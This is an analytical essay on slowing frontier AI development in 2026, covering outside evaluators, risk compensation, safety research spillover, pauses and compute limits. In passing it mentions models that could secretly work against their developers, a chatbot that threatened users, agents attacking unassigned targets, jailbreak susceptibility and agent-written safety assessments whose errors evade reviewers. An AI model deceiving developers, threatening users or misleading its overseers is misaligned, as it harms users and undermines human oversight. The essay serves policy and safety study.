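1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government support, partly because competitors who agree to hold back can look like a cartel.
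3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

### What the companies promised and what they did

Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call the day he made it. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among the major labs but noted that other forces were still pushing them to go faster.

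Anthropic kept its own commitment fairly quickly. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

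OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of what Altman had pledged in September. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

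| Promise or proposal | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic gives evaluators employee-like access | METR's team began work in October, and Anthropic can require it to redact some findings |
| OpenAI does the same | Four assessors have agreements, but with more limited access |
| Companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress | Companies promised outside evaluation, but announced no limit on the rate |
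| The US and other democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments | The US and China set up a dialogue and an incident channel, but no limits on development |
| Anthropic slows or pauses if others verifiably do so | Nobody has met the condition |

No company is known to have slowed its AI development by December. The steps companies took made them easier to inspect, which a slowdown would require, but inspection alone doesn't slow development.

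It would also be hard to tell if a company had slowed. Amodei's proposal allows training and technical progress to continue, and he warns that progress "will still seem fast". If AI keeps speeding up research, a company could hold back a lot and still improve its models faster than it did last year. To detect a slowdown, outsiders would have to know how fast the company could have gone.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers go faster, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. OpenAI later released data on how well its successive models predict text, which may give outsiders a rough way to track one part of its progress.

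### Does racing make a call for restraint less believable?

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company weakened its safety pledges and used its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day in the largest initial public offering on record, and that the statement had over 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

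The signers agree about Anthropic but not about restraint. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they include Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. The leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, also signed. So did the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming one of its evaluators. Some signers probably distrust Anthropic because it races, while others object to the rules it wants. We therefore can't infer from the number of signatures how many people would believe a call for restraint from a company that had never raced.

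The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argues that each of the three steps would benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the race. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the law requires it, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could later withdraw the invitation.

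A company's actions can be much stronger evidence of its sincerity than its statements. Suppose a government official thinks there is a 50% chance that a company sincerely wants to slow down. If a sincere company would publish an essay like Amodei's 90% of the time, and an insincere one would do so 60% of the time because the essay is good publicity, reading it should raise the official's confidence only to 60%. If the company then delays its most profitable new model, which a sincere company would do half the time and an insincere one only 5% of the time, the official's confidence should rise to about 94%. These probabilities are invented to illustrate why an essay is weak evidence even if its author means every word.

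Leading the race can also make a call for restraint more believable, because the leader seems to have the most to lose by slowing down. A company that is behind may want a slowdown just so it can catch up. But a slowdown that keeps companies in their current order can benefit the leader too. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may make pacing easier for other companies to accept, but it also makes the offer seem like less of a sacrifice.

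### Did racing make others listen?

The case that racing gave Anthropic influence rests mainly on how quickly its competitors responded to Amodei's 2026 essay. In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and no leading company did. Musk signed that letter and launched xAI the same year. In 2026, two competitors endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, and one of them gave outside assessors new access about two months later. Only a company with a frontier model can give evaluators access to it and challenge its rivals to do the same with theirs.

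But much else had changed since 2023. The models were far more capable, and AI agents had already attacked real targets. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer had signed the July petition, so Altman had reasons within his own company to agree with Amodei. It's also easier to endorse a slowdown that depends on everyone else than to begin one. The quick endorsements show that competitors were willing to agree with Anthropic in public, but they are much weaker evidence that its years of racing persuaded them.

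Governments were harder to move. The Times of Israel reports that Trump blamed the alarm on "very negative forces", and the Chinese government reacted to the parts of Amodei's plan that would contain China. The White House accord did include outside evaluation, which is close to Amodei's first step, but the essay may not have caused it. Frontier capabilities can also lead governments to restrict who uses a company's models. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest frontier models.

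The events of 2026 support a modest version of the race-to-the-top argument. Anthropic got competitors to copy measures that each company could adopt on its own, such as safety policies and outside evaluators, but it has not yet got any company, including itself, to slow down.

The harm from adding competitors is *reducible*. Researchers who want to study frontier models can join an evaluator such as METR instead of founding another AI company, though they will depend on developers for access and have less power over what gets built. The loss of credibility is also reducible, but only if a leading company makes a real sacrifice. For example, Anthropic could promise to delay its next major model for a fixed period if named competitors accept the same delay and the same inspections. It could lose revenue, and perhaps its lead to a company outside the deal, but its competitors would have a specific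 offer to accept or refuse.

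## When safer systems encourage faster development

Alignment research can undermine attempts to slow AI development. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable or easier to sell, an effect known as capability spillover. And a developer that has made its systems safer may feel free to build more powerful ones sooner, which economists call risk compensation.

Driving is the classic example of risk compensation. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found in 2007 that NASCAR drivers also took more risks as their cars became safer. Extra risk-taking usually offsets only part of the safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, a post about an interactive model of AI competition, cites seat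 belts and bicycle helmets as examples of this partial effect.

### Trading safety for speed

We can use a small model to see how much of a safety improvement a developer might cancel out. Suppose a developer chooses a speed *v*, which could stand for how fast it builds AI or how powerful a system it releases. Each unit of speed adds a hazard *h*, so the chance of disaster is *hv*. The developer gains *v* if all goes well and nothing if there is a disaster. Going faster also costs money, *cv*² in total, so the developer tries to maximise

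*v*(1 − *hv*) − *cv*²

At the best speed, going slightly faster no longer helps. Setting the derivative, 1 − 2*hv* − 2*cv*, to zero gives *v* = 1/(2(*h* + *c*)). The table shows what happens when safety research halves the hazard.

| Cost of speed (*c*) | Hazard (*h*) | Speed chosen (*v*) | Chance of disaster (*hv*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.67 | 33% |
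| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 25% |

If speed costs nothing, the developer goes twice as fast and the chance of disaster stays at 50%. If speed is expensive, the chance falls from 33% to 25%. It would have fallen to 17% at the old speed, so going faster cancels half the benefit.

These numbers are invented, and the results depend on what the developer wants and believes. The model assumes that more speed always brings more gain. A developer that is already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response to a safety improvement, so the full safety benefit remains.

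The model also assumes that the developer considers a disaster no worse than never building AI, which most people would dispute. If a disaster also reduces the developer's payoff by *D*, the best speed becomes (1 − *Dh*)/(2(*h* + *c*)). With *D* = 2 and no penalty for speed (*c* = 0), halving the hazard raises the chance of disaster from 30% to 40%. A developer that fears disaster is more cautious to begin with, so it has more room to speed up when the danger per unit of speed falls.

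Finally, the developer may be wrong about the hazard. Suppose speed is expensive again (*c* = 0.1, *D* = 0) and safety research cuts the hazard from 0.2 to 0.1, but the developer believes it has fallen to 0.05. The developer then chooses a speed of 3.33, and the chance of disaster is 33%, the same as before the research.

The developer can do all this without being reckless by its own standards. In the first two rows of the table, its expected gain doubles while its risk stays the same. But a disaster would also harm people who had no say in the decision and would have received little of the gain.

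### What competition adds

Competition gives developers another reason to use safety improvements to speed up development. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which companies can accept more risk in return for better performance. A safety breakthrough that everyone knows about makes each level of performance safer, but it also lets companies compete at levels they had considered too dangerous. This can erase the whole safety benefit, as Modeling Cooperation explains.

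Companies that already push performance as far as they can afford can't respond to safer systems by pushing it further, so safety research always reduces the risk from their systems. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care least about safety. If they are already fairly careful, a small improvement may just encourage them to take more risks, and only a large one is sure to help.

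*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a race in which safety research can increase the total danger. Two countries compete to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon, and each can deploy now or wait until it understands the technology better. A country that deploys the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. Each would rather lose than suffer a disaster. The paper uses "enmity" to mean how much a country minds losing.

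In one example, enmity between two countries is fairly low and one is a step ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, they can reach a stable outcome in which neither deploys anything until the trailing country catches up or the leader masters the technology. If the risk is below about 17%, both rush to deploy the most powerful version they have.

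With the paper's figures, the total chance that this race ends in disaster is about 4% when the risk per attempt is 21%. If safety research cuts the risk per attempt to 15%, the total rises to about 16%. Even a risk of 5% per attempt would leave the total at about 5%, slightly higher than before the research.

Greater enmity never makes the race safer in this model, but it makes safety research more useful, because bitter rivals are more likely to deploy their most powerful versions anyway. As with the careless companies in the other model, safety research does the most good when developers already show little restraint that it could weaken.

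The models differ on how often safety research will backfire. Modeling Cooperation thinks a net increase in risk is highly unlikely in practice, because its model produces one only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. In Stafford and colleagues' model, each country has only a few options, so a small safety improvement can cause a sudden switch from waiting to rushing. Most real choices are more gradual, but some, such as whether to field a weapon, are all-or-nothing. Stafford and colleagues say that major military powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons because a mistake could kill civilians or escalate a crisis. If engineers made the weapons somewhat safer, governments might decide to use them while the danger was still substantial.

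Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that there is also an opposite effect, in which a developer spends more on safety as it becomes more capable, provided that each extra bit of progress is worth less to it than the last. Redwood expects the effect to be weaker in practice because capability advances spread to other companies.

Safety research is most likely to lower total risk when developers are already going nearly as fast as they can, when going faster would be expensive, or when the research makes systems much safer. It is most likely to raise total risk when developers are holding back mainly because they fear disaster and the safety improvement is small or overrated.

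AI companies in 2026 look closer to the first situation. None is known to have slowed down, so safety research has little restraint to undo. That could change as systems become more dangerous. Under its February policy, Anthropic would delay a highly capable model in some circumstances until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk. Better safety methods would end such a delay sooner, as intended, but safety would then depend heavily on whether the argument is correct.

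### Did training from human feedback speed up AI?

The best-known alleged case of capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards harder alignment techniques. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

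In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argued that RLHF wasn't very important commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF once they needed it. He guessed that early work on RLHF had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. Researchers also needed to build the basic method before they could find out where it failed.

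One critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier model that had attracted far less attention. The critic said ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and estimated that it had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought that ChatGPT's convenient interface and improvements to the underlying model mattered more than RLHF. He estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

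In early 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot that insulted and threatened some of its users. The critic took this as evidence that companies couldn't make a product people would pay for without RLHF, since Microsoft seemed not to have used it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly. Nobody outside the company knew exactly how it had trained the model, so the episode couldn't settle the question.

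Another objection was that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good either. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". That is a fair reply, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit, because research that gives alignment researchers a useful tool a year early may also help companies improve their products sooner.

We can't rerun those years without RLHF, so all estimates of how much it sped up AI are guesses. But the argument over ChatGPT was mostly about whether people would use it, and much less about whether RLHF had made it more intelligent. A safety method can speed up AI just by making a model pleasant enough to sell, because the revenue and investment will pay for larger models.

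### When a safety score measures capability

Spillover would be easier to avoid if researchers could tell safety progress from capability progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how well the field's standard tests separate the two. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests.

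The table gives some of the results. A higher score on a test always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Test | What a model must do to score well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82% |
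| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | Be as confident as its accuracy justifies | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuse harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Lack knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |

Scores on about half the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. These correlations could arise simply because companies train larger models, which score higher on tests such as ETHICS without any safety research. They don't show that alignment researchers had been making models more capable by accident.

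Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as safety progress. They worry about misleading claims to the public, but a company could also mislead itself. If its safety scores rise, it may believe the hazard has fallen further than it has, like the developer in the model above who returned to a 33% risk of disaster.

The results also suggest that researchers can avoid some of the spillover by working on problems that don't disappear as models become more capable, such as jailbreaks and sycophancy, and by reporting how closely a new safety test tracks capability. The figures come from models available in 2024, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with newer models to know which problems still qualify. A weak correlation doesn't prove that a particular method has no spillover. For example, developers now train for what MT-Bench and the jailbreak tests measure,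 and the same round of training can affect both.

### Automating alignment research

Since 2026, the largest potential source of spillover has been the use of AI agents to do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They measured success by how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a well-trained strong model the agents closed. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days, and that the agents closed 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

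Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, treated this as an early, tentative sign that AI research can be automated. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved on the results, as people do when they try to make models more capable.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Teams of five agents read the research literature, trained small models for about half an hour at a time and shared their results on a leaderboard. Their best methods reduced all ten faults, and most of the gains carried over to larger models and to conversations the agents hadn't trained for. The agents did better than experienced human researchers on the seven faults for which the humans had submitted ideas, although the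 humans had no chance to revise those ideas.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 took the researcher's role and created data to train an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This check matters for safety because companies are more likely to adopt a method that doesn't damage their product. But it only detects losses of capability, so a method that made a model more capable would pass.

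The agents are probably a bigger source of spillover than any method they find. They search for training methods that raise a score, and a company could replace the honesty score with a programming score. Both research teams also published their code.

The same tools may even help capability research more than alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, train a model, test it and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model will behave well when it could do serious harm. They can't safely test this directly, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because the most serious faults may appear only after an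 agent has worked for days.

Automation could also make developers overconfident. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warn that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. People train the agents to produce work that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents built on the same model may also repeat one another's errors, which makes their combined studies look like stronger evidence than they are. A developer that trusted such an assessment could deploy a dangerous model that it would otherwise have held back.

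Even so, AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate capability research whether or not anyone automates alignment research. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code by June 2026. Public tools for alignment research therefore probably do little to speed up the leading companies, though they may help smaller ones more. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says that automation is becoming more important for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. If capability research will speed up anyway, leaving alignment research to humans would put it further behind.

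### Should researchers hold back safety methods?

Researchers might consider withholding some safety research because it can encourage speed, but this makes sense only if the developer would speed up enough to cancel more than the whole benefit of the research. One objection to withholding it is that companies would build the same systems with fewer protections. In the worked model with a cost of speed, the developer cancels half the benefit, but the chance of disaster still falls from 33% to 25%.

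Christiano also argued against holding back methods that make AI more useful. If people underestimate what AI can do, progress may be slower for a while, but companies will rush to catch up once they realise their mistake. They would then have less time to study powerful systems before the systems became dangerous.

Stafford and colleagues suggest narrower forms of restraint. Researchers could sometimes wait to share a safety method until it reduces the danger substantially, or focus on making less powerful versions of a technology safer so that governments prefer those versions. Both ideas suit weapons better than commercial AI, because a company that is going to release its most powerful model anyway needs protections for that model, and a partial improvement before the release may be worth more than a large one afterward.

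Rules on speed deal with risk compensation more directly. If a regulator had held the developer in the worked model to its original speed of 1.67, halving the hazard would have cut the chance of disaster to 17%, which is the full benefit of the safety improvement. A tax on speed can have the same effect. If it raised *c* from 0.1 to 0.2 as the hazard fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the developer would choose the same speed as before.

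*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models the price of computing power and similarly concludes that more expensive computing is likely to improve safety if the cost of keeping a system safe rises quickly as the system becomes more powerful.

But a speed limit helps only if a regulator can enforce it, and the regulator may be prone to risk compensation too. As AI systems seem safer, companies will ask for looser limits, and governments may agree based on a test that mostly measures capability. Real safety progress may sometimes justify faster development, so a permanent limit could delay useful medicines and other benefits.

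The conflict from risk compensation is *reducible*, but reducing it slows development and requires enforcing limits. Spillover from particular safety methods is often *avoidable*, because researchers can choose problems that greater capability doesn't solve. Spillover from automated research is harder to avoid. If researchers kept their tools private, independent scientists would find it harder to check and improve the work, and the largest companies would keep building similar tools for themselves.

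## What a pause costs alignment research

A limit on the speed of AI development would stop companies from treating safer methods as a reason to go faster. Critics reply that it would also hurt alignment research, because researchers could lose access to newer models and a broad ban could stop their experiments. They also warn that careless developers might ignore the limit and that progress might jump when it ended.

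### Would researchers have anything to study?

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) proposed a six-month pause soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 31,000 people signed it. It asked labs to spend the time making existing systems safer and agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would check. It also asked governments to set up AI regulators and fund technical safety research.

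Amodei doubts that labs could have done much for alignment in those six months. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment risks, he wrote, was like trying to learn about human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He now thinks extra time would be useful because today's models are, in his words, "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

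He is probably right about the most dangerous faults. Nobody could have used GPT-4 to find out why a swarm of agents attacks targets it was never given. But researchers in 2023 already had plenty of simpler faults to work on, and some are still unsolved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours a halt, made this point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In late 2025, for example, it was still fairly easy to trick frontier models into giving answers their developers had tried to prevent.

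Waiting for better models to study also makes a later pause harder to enforce. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls threefold every year. If that trend held for the roughly three and a half years between the open letter and Amodei's essay, the computing power needed fell about 45-fold, so inspectors would now have to watch much smaller groups of chips.

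Frontier models are also becoming useful for doing research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, argues that safety work needs time but that automated alignment research "helps a lot". During a halt, alignment researchers would have no better AI assistants than the ones they had when it began.

MIRI thinks it would be irresponsible to rely on AI assistants for alignment research. The first ones may be too weak to solve the hard problems quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. The assistants might also be misaligned. People who expect AI to do most alignment research therefore see a long halt as a serious loss, while those who expect the work to take humans decades see it as the only way to get enough time.

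Some of this loss is unavoidable if certain faults appear only in more powerful models, because nobody can study those faults directly during a pause. But studying them directly requires building those models, and MIRI fears that the worst faults will appear when it is too late to recover. Good timing can reduce the loss. A pause is most useful after models show faults like the ones researchers worry about, but before the models are powerful enough for those faults to cause a catastrophe. However, nobody can reliably predict when a new model will be that powerful.

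### Does stopping store up a jump?

Chips and training methods could keep improving while a pause prevented developers from using them to build larger models. When the pause ended, developers could use all of these improvements at once. This unused potential is called an **overhang**. Leicht (2026) raises a similar worry in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calling it a "blunder" to halt AI and then resume from a worse position.

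For an overhang to cause a large jump, four things have to be true:

1. Chips become more plentiful or faster during the pause.
2. Researchers keep finding better training methods.
3. Developers can quickly combine the two in a much more powerful model.
4. Governments lift the limit all at once.

We can estimate how much the first two matter. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing used in frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Suppose that governments ban larger training runs for two years and that this growth would otherwise have been 4.5-fold a year, with better methods adding another threefold. The table shows how much larger a training run could be when the ban ends, counting better methods as extra computing.

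| What keeps improving during the ban | Increase available after two years |
|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 182-fold |
| Chips only | 20-fold |
| Methods only | 9-fold |
| Neither | None |

Even in the first row, developers only end up where they would have been without a ban, but they get there in one step, so nobody has studied the models in between. Such a pause does harm if researchers learn less from two more years with the old models than they would have from a series of new ones.

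The 182-fold figure is probably too high. Companies buy many of their chips to develop new models, so a ban would remove one reason to buy them. AI chips also last only a few years, which limits how many a country can accumulate at a steady rate of production. AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI, so researchers without newer models would probably find better methods more slowly. But a company could buy chips to serve its customers during the ban and use them for training afterward.

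No government has banned large training runs, so there is no direct evidence of how chipmakers and researchers would respond to a ban. American export controls are a partial test, because they limit the chips available to Chinese companies. China responded by trying to build its own chips, which suggests that a limit can create new supply outside the countries that enforce it.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a model to estimate the effect of delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues. Dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. If that is roughly right, a ban on large training runs achieves little unless it also slows research.

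MIRI's draft treaty would ban research into both better training methods and more efficient AI chips. The US and China could also cap annual chip production at a level that would replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

Governments could therefore reduce the conflict over the overhang by limiting chip production and research, then raising the limit on training in small steps, with time to test the models at each step. But a ban on better training methods is also the part of a pause most likely to restrict alignment research.

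### What if only careful developers stop?

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's survey of options for American regulation, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. This is a good reply to the fear that China would keep advancing at its current speed. But copying can still help a company catch up with a leader that has stopped. After that, the company would have to make its own progress.

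MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered this objection by saying that six months was too short for others to catch up. MIRI later estimated that a six-month American pause would have used up the whole lead. But the letter asked for a pause that included "all key actors", so the objection applies to a pause that only some companies join, not to the one the letter proposed.

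If careless developers took the lead, alignment researchers at careful companies would no longer have the most capable models to study, and the new leaders might ignore what those researchers had learned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Lifland would accept some of this risk. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. The US would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the US would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. This plan limits US losses, provided the US can tell early enough that the negotiations have failed.

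MIRI argues that an agreement could work even if some countries refused to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could make it very hard for outsiders to build superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty also allows sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks on projects that try to build it.

If careful developers pause alone for longer than their lead lasts, the conflict is *unavoidable*. A broad agreement to pause makes the conflict *reducible*, but only if members are willing to enforce the agreement against countries that never signed.

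### What MIRI's treaty would allow

The draft treaty limits training by the number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Its drafters describe the limits as guesses that need more study.

| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training | Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Any training | Above 10²² but within the limits below | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
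| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ | Banned |
| Training of a new model | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lowest threshold and two years to reach the highest. Larger groups of chips would have to be in monitored facilities. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Training GPT-4 again would therefore exceed the limit at least tenfold.

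The treaty also restricts research at any scale if it would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to enforce. This covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. An international body would decide whether to ban each kind of research or allow it under supervision. Nobody in a member country could fund, teach or publish banned research. Scientists could still develop AI for narrower purposes, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

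Much alignment research could continue under these rules. Researchers could still run existing models in monitored facilities to test them, read their internal activity and look for ways to monitor them. They could also train small models without asking for permission. For example, the half-hour training runs in Chen and colleagues' experiments were probably far below the lowest threshold.

The rules would restrict researchers much more if they want to change how large models behave. For a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, further training would be limited to less than 1% of the original amount. Above 10²² operations, researchers would also have to use a method from an approved list, and officials would have to add any new alignment technique to it first. The ban on better training methods could cover some alignment techniques at any scale. Reinforcement learning from human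 feedback, for instance, made models both better behaved and more useful, so officials might have struggled to classify it.

The treaty addresses this problem mainly through exemptions. The international body could authorise "specific carveouts for activities such as safety evaluations", including training runs above the highest limit if it supervised them. It could also test new models itself, but would keep the details secret unless publishing them would help prevent human extinction. The US or China could veto any exemption.

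MIRI's researchers concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They also accept that the treaty would delay useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They don't list slower alignment research as a drawback, although it affects how the halt could end. One of their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions is that alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems. If those researchers could test new methods only on small or old models, their success would be weaker evidence that the methods work on a superintelligence.

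### Keeping safety research going under a limit

Exemptions are the simplest way to protect alignment research during a halt, but developers could use them to continue capability research by calling it alignment research. This is especially tempting with automated research, because the same agents can do both kinds of work. Officials could reduce the risk by approving each experiment separately and checking whether it made the model more capable. Researchers would then have to wait for approval, and a government that suspected a trick could block a useful project.

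Governments could also require companies to share their existing models with outside alignment researchers, so that more people could study the best models without anyone training a better one. But each additional user or copy makes theft easier, and an existing model can help design its successor. MIRI warns that inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a running model was doing forbidden research than to detect the training of a new one.

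A speed limit avoids some of these problems because frontier training continues. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has pledged to wait 14 days as a first step. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the pledge, which covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Alignment researchers can therefore use a new model immediately, which gives them a two-week head start over capabilities researchers.

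Fourteen days is enough time for some useful work. Anthropic's automated researchers produced their best-known alignment result in five. But Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short, and forecasts suggest that even the longer waiting period would provide only a few months.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
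| 14 days | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both forecasts rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. A company can get around the waiting period by continuing its research with its previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. A longer wait would make the older model a bigger handicap.

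A company could instead limit how much computing it spends on capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that cuts capability research from 64% of its computing to 19%. Most of the freed computing goes to serving customers, but the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. They estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Alignment researchers would have more time and more computing under such a limit.

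The company could evade such a cap by labelling capability research as safety work or by using computers that nobody monitors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes the use of unmonitored computers as a weakness of nearly all limits on the inputs to AI research. Auditors would therefore need to see all of the company's computing and judge what each project was for.

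Alignment research might be able to get more computing power without a slowdown, according to an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). In the model, an AI lab can take computing power for safety research from its customers or from capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking computing power from customers and spending it on safety early reduces that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research reduces it by less than one additional percentage point.

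These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research pays off. Gan also assumes that a regulator limits how long any capability can be delayed, so the model can't show whether a halt lasting decades would be better. If alignment needs years of human thought or slow experiments, extra computing power won't replace the missing time.

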